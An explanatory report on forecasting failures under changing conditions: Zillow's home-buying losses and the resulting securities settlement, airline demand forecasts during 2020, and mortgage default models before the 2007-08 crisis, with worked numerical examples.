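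### Why Zillow didn't just lower its offers

By the end of September, Zillow had already signed contracts for thousands more homes, so lowering its offers in October would not have changed the prices of those homes. The district court's summary of the complaint says Zillow had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes in total, which implies that about 8,000 were still under contract at the end of September. The company expected to complete those purchases and resell the homes at a loss. They account for most of the loss it forecast for the fourth quarter, and that forecast loss was about 45% of the two quarters' combined total.

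Zillow had an earlier warning. Its second-quarter result was far outside the range it had set itself, 200 basis points on either side of breakeven. But the error had made money, and the company kept expanding. Forecasts that are 6% too low in one quarter are good reason to fear a large miss the other way, particularly if the response is to raise every forecast.

Barton told analysts that Zillow could solve the forecasting problem in most markets. But he worried about how large the business would need to be to offer sellers a fair price and still make money, which might be ten or twenty times its size in 2021. Zillow put the price swings it had just seen into its financial model and found that the business would probably endanger the whole company at some point. Barton said he could have called the pandemic a freak event and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more shocks.

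This argument is about how much money to risk, and it holds even if the overlays caused most of the 2021 loss. The next shock came within months. *One Year Later* estimates that the closure probably spared Zillow at least another billion dollars, although the company also missed the profitable spring of 2022.

### The lawsuit

Shareholders sued in November 2021, two weeks after the closure, alleging that Zillow had misled investors. They said its August statements about better pricing models concealed the overlays, and its statements about lower renovation costs concealed the cuts in repairs and contractors' pay. Zillow's lawyers denied fraud.

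In August 2024, the district court allowed the case to proceed as a class action for people who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. Zillow appealed, and the Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2025) upheld the decision on 26 September 2025. The main question on appeal was whether Zillow's August 2021 statements could have kept its share price inflated. The judges held that Zillow's later disclosures were closely enough related to those statements for the class action to continue. They did not decide whether the allegations were true or what had caused the losses on the houses.

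Zillow then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. While that request was pending, the district court scheduled a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The justices refused the request on 5 October 2026, as the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 25-1365* (2026) shows.

On 28 October, Zillow announced that it would pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the class action, without admitting wrongdoing. Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that Zillow expects insurance to cover about $48 million of that. The payment is weak evidence about who was right. Zillow had argued in its petition that companies settle even baseless class actions to avoid risking billions in damages.

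The settlement needs a judge's approval. Hagens Berman (2026) announced that it would ask for preliminary approval, and there was no report by early December 2026 that the court had granted it. If the court approves the settlement, there will be no trial, and the public may never see the most useful evidence, which would be a list of the algorithm's valuation of each house and Zillow's offer for it.

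## Why did airline demand forecasts stop working in 2020?

Airlines have used demand forecasts for more than 30 years to decide which fares to offer and when, a practice called revenue management. The plane usually flies even if the forecast is wrong, but the airline may sell a seat cheaply when someone else would have paid more, or hold it for a passenger who never comes and earn nothing from it. In 2020 passenger numbers collapsed, and the people who still flew booked at different times, cancelled more often and travelled for different reasons. Airlines could have scaled their forecasts down to match the lower numbers, but that would not have corrected for the changes in behaviour.

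### From booking records to a forecast

An airline sells similar seats in several fare classes, each with its own price and conditions. For each flight, it tracks a booking curve, which shows total bookings against days left before departure. *Average booking curves draw exponential functions* describes this curve as a traditional focus of revenue management because it relates directly to how full the plane will be.

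The records show bookings, which can be lower than demand. If the airline closes its $100 class 30 days before departure, nobody can book at $100 after that, however many people want to. The airline therefore has to estimate the demand it turned away, which is called unconstraining. *Modeling price-sensitive demand in turbulent times* (Meyer, Kauermann and colleagues, 2024) uses one simple method as a benchmark. The method fills in the closed days with the average number of bookings from when the fare was available. If a flight sold 80 seats at $100 before the class closed, and similar flights that kept it open sold another 25, the system records a demand of 105.

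The system then uses the corrected figures from past flights to estimate the average demand for each class and how much it varies, allowing for season and day of the week. It updates the estimate as bookings come in. If flights on a route usually have 40% of their final bookings 30 days before departure, a flight with 48 bookings at that point should end up with about 120.

### How many seats to hold back

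Leisure travellers tend to book early and cheaply, while business travellers book late and pay more. The airline has to decide how many seats to keep for the late bookers. The standard answer for two fares is Littlewood's rule, which Eren, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting*, state as follows. With s seats left, sell at the low fare f₂ only if

f₂ ≥ f₁ · P(D₁ > s)

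Here f₁ is the high fare and D₁ is the demand for it. The right-hand side is what the airline can expect to earn by holding the seat, which is the high fare times the chance that a high-fare passenger will need it.

Suppose a plane has 150 seats and fares of $400 and $100, and demand for the $400 fare is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. The airline should hold a seat as long as the chance of needing it for a $400 passenger is above 25%. There is a 75% chance that high-fare demand exceeds 50, so with 50 seats left, holding one is worth about $300. The chance that it exceeds 85 is 5%, so with 85 left, holding one is worth about $19. The break-even point is 60 + 0.674 × 15, or about 70, so the airline protects 70 seats and sells at most 80 at $100.

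Now high-fare demand falls to an average of 20, with a standard deviation of 10, while 100 people want the low fare. The right number of seats to protect is 20 + 0.674 × 10, or about 27, but the system still protects 70.

| | Protecting 70 seats | Protecting 27 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fare passengers | 80 | 100 |
| High-fare passengers (average) | 20 | 20 |
| Empty seats | 50 | 30 |
| Revenue | $16,000 | $18,000 |

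Under the old rule, the airline turns away 20 people and flies with 50 empty seats. The flight earned about $31,000 on average before the change and earns about $15,000 less now. A perfect update to the rule would recover only $2,000 of that drop. If low-fare demand had also fallen, to 80 or below, the old rule would have turned nobody away and cost nothing. Holding back too many seats therefore did little harm on the emptiest flights of 2020, but it did more harm when holidaymakers came back and business travellers did not.

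Airlines sell more than two fares, so they commonly use extensions of Littlewood's rule developed by MIT researcher Peter Belobaba. These extensions need a demand forecast for every fare class.

### What changed in 2020

Global demand fell by 90% to 95% in the spring of 2020, according to *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022), a summary of four industry conferences. *A novel resilience analysis methodology for airport networks system* cites figures from the UN's aviation agency that put world passenger traffic 60% below its 2019 level in 2020, 49% below in 2021 and 26% to 28% below in 2022.

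The booking curve changed too. *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021), from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, reports that the booking horizon had shrunk to around 10 days. Suppose that only 20% of passengers on the route above now book at least 30 days ahead. A flight that will end up with 120 passengers then has 24 bookings 30 days before departure. The system still treats those bookings as 40% of the total, so it forecasts 60 passengers.

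Meyer and colleagues found a different pattern in one airline's data for flights from six European countries. Before 2020, bookings had become steadily more frequent as departure approached. From 2020 to April 2021 the curve was flat, with bookings arriving sporadically throughout the period. Meyer and colleagues suggest that cheap tickets with free cancellation may have contributed. If bookings come in more evenly, a larger share of them is early. The old curve then makes the forecast too high instead of too low, so an airline that knew its curve was wrong could still have corrected it in the wrong direction.

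Cancellations further weakened the link between early bookings and final demand. INFORMS reports that nearly all tickets had become refundable, and the Turkish airline Pegasus let customers change theirs as often as they liked. A booking was therefore a weaker sign than before that someone would fly, because they might only be keeping the option open.

Leisure travel also recovered faster than business travel, especially on domestic routes. This is the shift in the seat example, where only the low-fare demand is present. An analyst at Alaska Airlines said at one of the conferences that even the leisure passengers were unusual, because many had travel credits and unused holiday and cared less about price. Meyer and colleagues, however, found no visible change in how passengers responded to price, either during the first two waves of infection or between them. They concluded that safer conditions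 would bring travellers back, but that cheaper tickets probably would not. Their estimates are better evidence than an analyst's impression because they come from bookings, but they cover European routes, and Alaska's market may have been different.

Airlines also kept changing the number of seats. In December 2019, eight large American airlines scheduled on average 98.5% of the capacity they had planned in September, but in December 2020 they scheduled 55.5%, according to Vinod's *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic*. Smaller planes make a wrong forecast more expensive. If the airline in the example switches to a plane with 100 seats and still protects 70, it sells only 30 cheap seats and loses about $3,700 compared with the right rule, up from $2,000 on the larger plane.

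When the pandemic began, Air Canada was testing a new demand forecast on part of its network to find out how much a better forecast was worth. *Assessing the Impact* (2021) reports that revenue and schedules changed so drastically that nobody could work out the forecast's effect.

### What airlines did

A vice president of the Dutch airline KLM said that its old booking curves were no longer relevant and that the training data for its machine-learning models were no longer valid. INFORMS reports that many airlines went back to forecasting by hand and looked for ways to use a shorter history and pick up trends sooner. American Airlines tracked changes in international demand daily and sometimes hourly.

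Airlines also looked for data that did not depend on the past. Lufthansa added infection and vaccination figures to its forecasts, and Southwest used the number of people passing through airport security. Alaska Airlines found that changes in searches for coronavirus dashboards, and later for "vaccine appointment", preceded changes in bookings by about a week.

The most common new source of data was online searches for flights. The software company Sabre tested these data on the 250 largest markets in North America, and Garrow and colleagues report that using them cut the average error in predicting market size from 17.7% to 6.3%. However, this result comes from a company that sells forecasting systems, and it concerns whole markets, which are easier to predict than the demand for one fare class on one flight. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and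 deep learning*, a 2025 study, found a much smaller benefit in the Chinese resort of Sanya. Internet data reduced the error there by 5% to 7%, depending on the measure, in a test period that included the start of the pandemic.

Most airlines kept people in charge. At Air Canada, analysts were shown where a neural network's forecast differed most from the standard one, and they decided whether to change anything. The network had improved forecast accuracy by more than 25% on 60 routes before the pandemic. During the pandemic, the developers also gave it invented data for different speeds of recovery, because the historical data contained nothing similar.

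Software start-ups saw an opportunity to replace airlines' older revenue management systems. Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up* reports that Flyr signed five of its seven airline customers within six months, and that AirAsia had moved to a system from Kambr, another start-up. Judson Rollins, a consultant and former revenue manager at Air New Zealand, said the start-ups' systems could adapt to market changes more readily than the older ones. The new contracts show that airlines were unhappy with their existing systems, but not that the new forecasts were better.

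### Vinod's proposal

Ben Vinod, who was chief scientist at Sabre until 2020, argued that airlines should stop relying on forecasts from historical data while demand was so unpredictable. In its place, Vinod (2021), in *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management*, proposes a cycle of monitoring and correction:

1. The airline chooses indicators, such as revenue, market share and the number of passengers it turns away, and sets a threshold for each.
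2. Software checks the indicators, some of them every minute, and raises an alert when one misses its threshold.
3. A decision tree traces the problem to a particular market and a likely cause, such as a competitor's price cut.
4. The airline responds with a demand lever, such as a promotion, or a supply lever, such as a smaller plane. Demand levers work almost immediately, while supply levers take a few weeks.

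The stated goal is to minimise maximum regret, which means limiting the most the airline could lose through a wrong decision, even if that means giving up some revenue. Researchers already knew such robust methods well. Some need only the lowest and highest possible demand, with no forecast in between. Vinod says airlines had shown little interest because the methods are cautious and, in simulations, always earn less than standard revenue management.

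Those simulations favour the standard methods if they assume that the demand forecast is right. Eren and colleagues at the software company PROS ran simulations in which the forecast was wrong. Their own method doesn't use a forecast. It estimates what each seat on completed flights was worth, given the bookings that came later, and trains a neural network to predict those values. Its revenue stayed within 1% of the best possible in a wide range of settings, while the standard method did worse the more its demand assumptions were off. But the new method still learns from past bookings, and its inventors designed the simulations, which are therefore likely to favour it.

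Vinod gives no calculation that would minimise regret, and acknowledges in the later paper that airlines still have to try the approach to learn its benefits. The approach also depends on history more than it first appears to, because the revenue plan is a kind of forecast and one of the causes in the decision tree is a booking pace below the historical average.

The seat example shows how the alerts could mislead. One of Vinod's main warning signs is a displacement rate, the share of demand the airline turns away in each class, that fails to rise from the most expensive class to the cheapest. In the example the rate is 0% in the $400 class and 20% in the $100 class, so the flight passes the check while protecting 43 seats too many. An alert for low revenue would go off, but most of the missing revenue can't be recovered. A promotion, one of the suggested responses, would attract more customers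 for the old rule to turn away. The right response is to release the protected seats. Vinod also lists manual overrides, which could do this, but an analyst would have to realise that the protection level was the problem.

### Which data to keep afterwards

Some American airlines had record bookings by March 2022, according to *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020* (Garrow, 2022). *The Risk of Aircraft-Acquired SARS-CoV-2 Transmission during Commercial Flights* reports that world traffic was back to 94% of its 2019 level by the end of 2023. A forecasting system that had fully adapted to the pandemic now underestimated demand, the opposite of the error in 2020.

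This error can cost more than the original one. Suppose the airline in the example has learned to protect only 27 seats, and high-fare demand then returns to an average of 60. If 130 people want the low fare, the airline sells 123 cheap seats and has only 27 left for the $400 passengers. The plane is full, so nothing looks wrong, but the airline earns about $23,000 instead of $31,000. The $8,000 loss is four times what the outdated rule cost when demand fell.

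In *COVID Task Force 2*, a blog post from the first lockdowns, PROS says that its forecasting system generally takes 8 to 16 weeks to adapt. Airlines could make it learn faster, but the system would then treat the empty spring of 2020 as part of the normal seasonal pattern and forecast another empty spring for 2021. PROS advised airlines to exclude the lockdown bookings from the stored history, which protected later forecasts but did not improve forecasts of current demand.

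The travel-technology company Amadeus tried to solve both problems by splitting the forecast. It froze its pre-pandemic history and used it for patterns it expected to last, such as those by season and day of the week. It re-estimated total volume, booking curves and willingness to pay from current sales. If a route used to carry 1,000 passengers in a normal week and 40% more at Christmas, and recent sales suggest a new normal level of 600, the Christmas forecast becomes 840. Garrow and colleagues report that monthly and weekday patterns stayed stable through the pandemic. This is a little surprising, since business and leisure travellers tend to prefer different days, and the finding may not hold on routes that lost most of their business traffic.

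In *The role of revenue management in modern airline retailing*, a post on Amadeus's blog, Torre (2025) claims that the method improved forecast accuracy at the Scandinavian airline SAS by 30% on 92 routes. The comparison is with accuracy before the pandemic, so it doesn't show how another method would have done in the same months. Torre also says that 10% more accuracy can bring 1% more revenue and presents this as a result of the method, but Amadeus was already quoting that figure before the product was available to customers.

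Meyer and colleagues describe an airline pricing model whose demand predictions no longer applied once the pandemic began. The model had raised revenue by about 6% in a live test in 2016 and by 2.4% when the airline extended it to some 360 routes. It had learned only from flights that had already departed, because only those had complete booking histories. The new version also used current bookings for flights up to a year ahead. Those flights still had many bookings to come, which could make demand for later months look too low. Meyer and colleagues judged that the newer data were worth the risk of a biased seasonal pattern.

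Studies from other industries mostly advise against discarding the old data. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) warns that machine-learning models may not have enough data without the pre-pandemic years. It recommends dividing the history into normal, panic-buying and later periods, and adjusting the share of each in the training data until the model performs well. *Does historical data still matter for demand forecasting*, a study of small hotels, finds that past bookings remained useful with a simple method that adds recent pickup to current bookings. If a hotel has 12 rooms booked for a date eight days away, and recent dates gained an average of 9 bookings in their last eight days, the forecast is 21. The method needs no assumption about the year as a whole, which helps when the market is changing, but it is less useful for setting fares months ahead.

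Forecasts based on old data without adjustment did badly. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) tested models trained on pre-pandemic data against post-pandemic arrivals. Errors were considerably larger for every shift except the night shift, and the study recommends retraining as soon as there are enough new data. Although the study covers hospital visits rather than airline bookings, the result supports Amadeus's idea that only some patterns survive a shock.

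Another option is to choose past departures whose bookings most resemble those of the present one, regardless of date. Ahlberg, Mirkina and colleagues (2022) tested this on ferries in *On the selection of relevant historical demand data for revenue management*. In principle, the method could draw on pandemic sailings during a new outbreak and ignore them otherwise. But the test used 150 departures from February 2020, just before the pandemic reached the business, and the better version's revenue estimates were not statistically distinguishable from the previous year's results. The method also uses a reference departure to fill in the bookings still to come. In this test, the reference was the same sailing a year earlier, which would have been a poor guide in 2020 or 2021.

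The right time to return to the old data also differed between markets. Wu and Blake (2023), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Crisis on Air Travel Demand*, found that domestic air travel in China had recovered sharply twice by January 2022, while international travel showed no sign of recovering. Air Canada planned to decide market by market when to return. It had already developed a procedure for its forecasts of how many passengers would not turn up, and it returned to historical data when the resulting forecasts were consistent and stable. Stability is a weak test on its own, because a forecast based on frozen data from 2019 would also be stable. The airline would also need to compare the forecasts with how many passengers actually turned up.

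## Why did credit models miss the mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008?

For about 12% of the mortgages that Americans took out in 2007, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, went bankrupt or faced foreclosure within two years. For 2004 mortgages, the share was 3.5% for house purchases and 1.7% for refinancing, as Kiefer and Mayock found in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020).

Lenders, rating agencies and investors all had statistical models of default, but the losses still surprised them. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame a fall in house prices that analysts had considered but thought unlikely. Others blame lenders who stopped checking borrowers carefully. Kiefer and Mayock argue that default models fail whenever the economy changes, with or without a housing boom.

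### From a loan application to an interest rate

The traditional default model is a logistic regression:

P(default) = eˢ / (1 + eˢ), where s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts the lender has when it makes the loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the house). Analysts estimate the β's from old loans whose outcomes they know. If s is −3, the borrower's chance of default is 4.7%, and if s is −2, it is 11.9%. Software can then approve or reject the application and set the interest rate.

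If a model predicts that 2% of similar borrowers will default each year, and the lender loses 40% of the loan on each default, the lender must add 0.8 percentage points to the interest rate to cover those losses. If 4% default instead, the lender falls short by 0.8 points, or $1,600 a year on a $200,000 loan. An airline can respond to a bad forecast by changing tomorrow's fares, but a lender can't correct that mistake by raising the rate on an existing mortgage.

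### How tranches magnify small errors

Subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, made up about a quarter of new American mortgages in 2005 and 2006. Lenders sold many of these loans into pools of thousands, and investors bought claims on each pool's payments, a process called securitisation. The claims are divided into tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, the mezzanine tranche the next, and the senior tranche loses money only after the others have lost everything.

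The value of a senior tranche therefore depends on how often borrowers default together. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 10% chance of default and their defaults are independent, the number of defaults will almost always be between 70 and 130. If the borrowers all depend on the same housing market, 400 defaults become possible.

A standard way to calculate this is the one-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each borrower i a number for how well things go during the loan:

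Aᵢ = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

M is the state of the economy, which all the borrowers share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ measures how closely two borrowers' fortunes move together. A borrower with default probability p defaults if Aᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. In a very large pool, personal luck averages out, so the share of borrowers who default depends only on the economy:

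share in default = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ) )

If p is 10%, ρ is 0.1 and each default costs half the loan, a pool loses 5% on average. When the economy is two standard deviations below normal (M = −2), about 25% of borrowers default and the pool loses 12%. If the senior tranche is safe until the pool has lost 20%, it loses money only when more than 40% of borrowers default. This happens when M is below −3.3, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

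| Default probability | Correlation ρ | Average pool loss | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 15% | 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 0.2 | 7.5% | 3.5% |

Raising the default probability by half makes a senior loss 12 times as likely. Doubling the correlation makes it 18 times as likely without changing the average loss on the pool. Together, the two changes raise the chance to about 70 times the original estimate.

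The correlation is also very hard to estimate from data collected during a boom, because while house prices rise everywhere, M is never very negative and the records contain few cases of borrowers defaulting together.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explained how tranches magnify such errors, and how banks magnify them further by pooling tranches from many deals and slicing those pools too. In the original example, a mezzanine tranche that absorbs the pool's losses between 10% and 12% has a 2.7% chance of losing everything. Combining a hundred such tranches from different pools doesn't spread the risk if every pool depends on the same M. All hundred tranches then fail together, so even the senior slice of the new pool has a 2.7% chance of losing everything. With a default probability of 15%, that chance is 12%. This is the extreme case, because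 real pools differ by region.

Investors lost confidence quickly once defaults rose. An index based on the highest-rated subprime tranches fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007 (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*).

### The fall in house prices

A homeowner who loses a job while prices are rising can usually sell the house and repay the loan. If the house is worth less than the debt, that way out is closed. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, therefore split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

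df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Analysts could have misjudged df/dp, the sensitivity of foreclosures (f) to house prices (p), or dp/dt, the path of house prices over time (t).

To find out which, Gerardi and colleagues fitted the industry's usual kind of default model to data up to 2004, as an analyst could have done in 2005, then gave it the house prices that actually followed. The model forecast a large rise in foreclosures starting in 2007. It extrapolated reasonably well, given that lenders had made almost all the subprime loans in the data between 1998 and 2004, when prices were not falling.

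The forecast was less accurate with the loan records the industry used than with records that followed each homeowner. If someone refinances twice and then defaults, the loan records show two successes and one failure, while the homeowner's record shows only the failure. Refinancing is easy in a boom, so loan records from a boom contain many of these successes. The homeowner records covered Massachusetts from the late 1980s, including a period of falling house prices, but the industry apparently made little use of them.

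Modellers still face this problem. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) trains default models on Fannie Mae loans made in or before 2005 and tests them on loans from 2007 to 2009. It, too, counts a loan that the borrower pays off early as a non-default, and it acknowledges that the mix of outcomes under that label changes with refinancing conditions.

Analysts' reports suggest that they understood how sensitive losses were to house prices. In 2005, a large investment bank forecast that a typical subprime deal would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5% over its life. In the example above, that loss would wipe out the thin mezzanine tranche but leave the senior one untouched. The bank gave this "meltdown" a 5% chance, so the scenario added only 0.85 percentage points to the expected loss. It gave a 50% chance to a 5% rise in prices and a 15% chance to an 11%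 rise.

By late 2008, market prices implied that such a deal would lose 18.3%, and Gerardi and colleagues call the bank's forecast prescient. But the match is partly luck. American house prices had by then fallen much more than 5% from their peak, so the bank may have overestimated how sensitive losses were to house prices. Market prices can also exaggerate expected losses during a panic.

The 5% estimate may also have been reasonable, since unlikely things do happen. Economists disagreed at the time about whether houses were overpriced, and Gerardi and colleagues take no side on whether anyone could have predicted the fall. But a 5% chance of a national meltdown is very different from a separate 5% chance of losses on each deal, because a bank holding a hundred such deals would suffer on all of them at once in a meltdown.

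Gerardi and colleagues also test two other popular explanations. The first is that lenders made riskier loans in 2005 and 2006. They did, mainly by lending more against each house, and investors couldn't easily see the full extent of this. But the average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category of loans from 2004, so the change in the mix of loans was too small to explain the losses. The second is that payments jumped on many subprime loans, which had a low interest rate for two years and then a much higher one. This can't explain much, because most borrowers who defaulted did so long before the jump.

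### Less careful screening

Rajan, Seru and Vig think the relation between borrowers' records and their chance of default had itself changed, which is concept shift. They distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information that a lender can't easily prove to anyone else. For example, a loan officer may learn from an interview that an applicant is about to lose a job. Finding this out takes time, and the lender benefits from it only if it keeps the loan. An investor who buys the loan sees the credit score but can't tell whether anyone held the interview, so the lender gets the same price either way.

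Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper. Ninety have a 5% chance of default, and ten have a 50% chance that only an interview would reveal. A lender that interviews applicants turns those ten away, and 5% of its loans default. A lender that skips the interviews accepts everyone, and 9.5% default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict 5% for both lenders, because their borrowers look the same on paper.

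This is a version of the Lucas critique, because the model's parameters depended on lenders' incentives. To test it, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and applied it to later loans. The model predicted too few defaults from 2001 onwards, and the error grew as securitisation spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation of their income, for whom soft information should matter most. In a repeat of the test using only loans from the earlier period, the average error for loans with little documentation was about zero.

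Interest rates also changed as the theory predicts. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans. By 2006, they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were basing their decisions on little else.

Falling house prices could have caused some of the same errors, because borrowers with low scores and small deposits are also the most exposed to price falls. The best evidence against this is that the model already underpredicted defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model on a moving window of recent loans and added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan was made, about half of the error remained.

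Poor screening may not explain all of the remaining half. State averages hide towns where prices fell much further, and data from boom years contain little information about falling prices. Some of the error could also come from changes unrelated to soft information, such as the extra debt that investors couldn't see.

### Failures outside the boom

Kiefer and Mayock tested default models on American mortgages of all kinds, not only subprime ones. They fitted a model to the loans from each year between 2004 and 2016 and used it to predict defaults within 24 months for every year's loans, which gave 169 combinations. They measured the error as

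100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

A model fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults on purchase loans from 2007 and 52% too few on refinancing loans. A lender that added 0.8 percentage points to its interest rate to cover the predicted defaults on purchase loans would have needed to add about 1.3. A model fitted to 2007 purchase loans predicted 363% too many defaults in 2015. Models did well when the economy was steady. One fitted to 2012 purchase loans was never off by more than 20% over the next four years.

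Kiefer and Mayock explain the failures with a little algebra. Suppose default depends on a trigger event E, such as owing more than the house is worth, possibly combined with a loss of income:

D = β₀ + β₁E

The lender can't know E in advance, so it uses the loan-to-value ratio x as a stand-in. In any one year, E is roughly δ₀ + δ₁x. Substituting this gives

D = (β₀ + β₁δ₀) + β₁δ₁x

The model estimates the product β₁δ₁. This estimate changes with δ₁, which depends on house prices, even if people react to the trigger the same way every year and β₁ stays constant.

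Suppose two families buy $200,000 houses, one with a $190,000 loan and the other with a $140,000 loan. If prices rise by 10%, both owe less than their houses are worth, so the size of the loan doesn't seem to matter. If prices fall by 10%, the first family owes $10,000 more than its house is worth, while the second still owes less.

In the 2007 data, borrowers with almost no deposit were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who had borrowed less than 60% of the home's value, but in the 2016 data the gap was under 1 point. In a long-running survey of American households, raising a family's mortgage debt by 10% of the home's value increased its chance of owing more than the home was worth two years later by about 1 percentage point in the surveys from 1999 to 2003, but by 5 points in 2009.

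Kiefer and Mayock also connect their results to the Lucas critique, because people who expect prices to rise may choose different loans. This is plausible, but the unstable estimates are not good evidence for it, since Kiefer and Mayock's own algebra shows that the estimates would change even if nobody's behaviour did. Rajan and colleagues have better evidence, because they predicted which borrowers the errors would affect.

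### Training on good times and bad

A possible remedy is to fit the model to both good and bad years. Kiefer and Mayock tested this by fitting models to every year except the one they wanted to predict. They also gave the models the actual changes in house prices, interest rates and unemployment over the following two years. The table shows the models' errors for purchase loans.

| Year of loans | Logistic, worst single training year | Logistic, mixed years | Logistic, mixed years, economy known | Random forest, mixed years, economy known |
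|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | +168% | +47% | −7% | +119% |
| 2007 | −85% | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2012 | +225% | +68% | −1% | +4% |
| 2015 | +363% | +111% | +32% | −27% |

Training on a mix of years prevented the logistic model's worst errors, but it still missed more than half of the defaults on 2007 loans. Its predictions reflected roughly average conditions, so it predicted too few defaults in a crisis and too many in a recovery. When it was also given data on future economic conditions, it missed only 4% of the defaults on 2007 loans.

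No lender could have achieved that result, because the training data for the 2007 forecast included loans from 2008 to 2016 and the lender would also have needed a perfect economic forecast. The remedy was also unreliable for refinancing loans. When trained on mixed years and given the actual economic conditions, the logistic model overpredicted 2015 defaults by 563%, which was worse than any model trained on a single year.

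A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns than logistic regression, usually did worse than the logistic model. This suggests that the logistic model did not fail only because it was too simple. Mixed training brought little overall improvement. It avoided the most extreme underpredictions but produced huge overpredictions for the crisis years.

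This failure is weak evidence against machine learning in general. Kiefer and Mayock trained the forest on samples with equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults, and counted a loan as a default if at least 70% of the trees voted for default. They chose the 70% cutoff using loans from 2004. The predicted total depends heavily on that cutoff, so part of the failure may come from the cutoff rather than from what the forest learned.

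### Where the explanations conflict

Gerardi and colleagues reject securitisation as the main cause, because most of the uncertainty about losses came from house prices rather than the quality of lending. Yet their models often predicted too few defaults even when given the actual house prices. They admit that this could reflect a hidden decline in lending standards or a poor model of how foreclosures respond to large price falls, and that nobody had managed to separate the two explanations.

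The studies' numbers agree more closely than their interpretations. Rajan and colleagues found that about half of the error remained after they accounted for house prices. When Kiefer and Mayock tested 2006 models on 2007 loans, using actual economic conditions cut the error from 37% to 12% for purchase loans and from 52% to 32% for refinancing, leaving about a third and three-fifths of the error respectively. House prices and the wider economy probably explain about half of what the models missed, and perhaps more. Worse screening is a plausible cause of some of the rest.

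Kiefer and Mayock find the securitisation argument unsatisfying because models also failed after 2008, when the private market for mortgage securities had almost vanished. Their results show that models can fail without private securitisation, but securitisation could still have made the failures worse in 2005. The later errors were also often less dangerous, because a lender that predicts too many defaults loses customers, while one that predicts too few, as in 2007, could go bankrupt. For example, a model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 42% for purchases and 52% for refinancing, even when given the actual economic conditions.

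The instability that Kiefer and Mayock found is also compatible with Gerardi and colleagues' success in estimating the sensitivity to prices. A model that uses only the loan-to-value ratio at origination relies on an assumption about how the borrower's equity will change. Gerardi and colleagues tracked homeowners' equity as prices changed, so their estimates were closer to β₁, the part that may stay stable.

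### Could lenders have retrained in time?

If house prices were the main problem, retraining on recent loans would not have helped much in 2006, because those loans were made during a boom. Keeping older data from places like Massachusetts and giving more weight to the meltdown scenario would have been more useful. If screening was the problem, recent loans were the right ones to use, since they came from the new, careless lenders. But Rajan and colleagues tried retraining on a moving window of loans, and it still left a large error.

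Lenders also can't retrain a model on new loans until they know which borrowers defaulted. Regulated institutions such as Fannie Mae often need several model updates a year, according to *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025). But if defaults are counted over 24 months, a lender pricing mortgages in January 2007 had complete results only for loans made up to January 2005. The model that underpredicted 2007 defaults by 37% used outcomes from 2006 loans, which no lender would have in full until the end of 2008. A lender could count defaults over 12 months instead, but it would miss borrowers who defaulted later.

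After the crisis, the delay in getting loan results could make models overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. A lender that retrained on 2007 loans as soon as it had their results would have been using data from the worst-performing loans just as new loans were becoming much safer.

### Recent tests of machine-learning models

Newer studies find that models are much better at ranking borrowers than at predicting how many will default. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compared a new method with logistic regression and XGBoost. All three ranked borrowers somewhat less accurately in a later period, but the new method remained the most accurate.

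In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 2013 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and tested them on loans from 2016. These were personal loans, so house prices were not directly involved. The models ranked the 2016 borrowers by risk slightly better than the 2013 borrowers, though none ranked them well. But the recorded default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities of default were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

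Inaccurate default probabilities are an immediate problem for a lender that uses them to set interest rates. A lender that only decides whom to accept can tolerate them for a while, because the model still ranks the safest applicants first.

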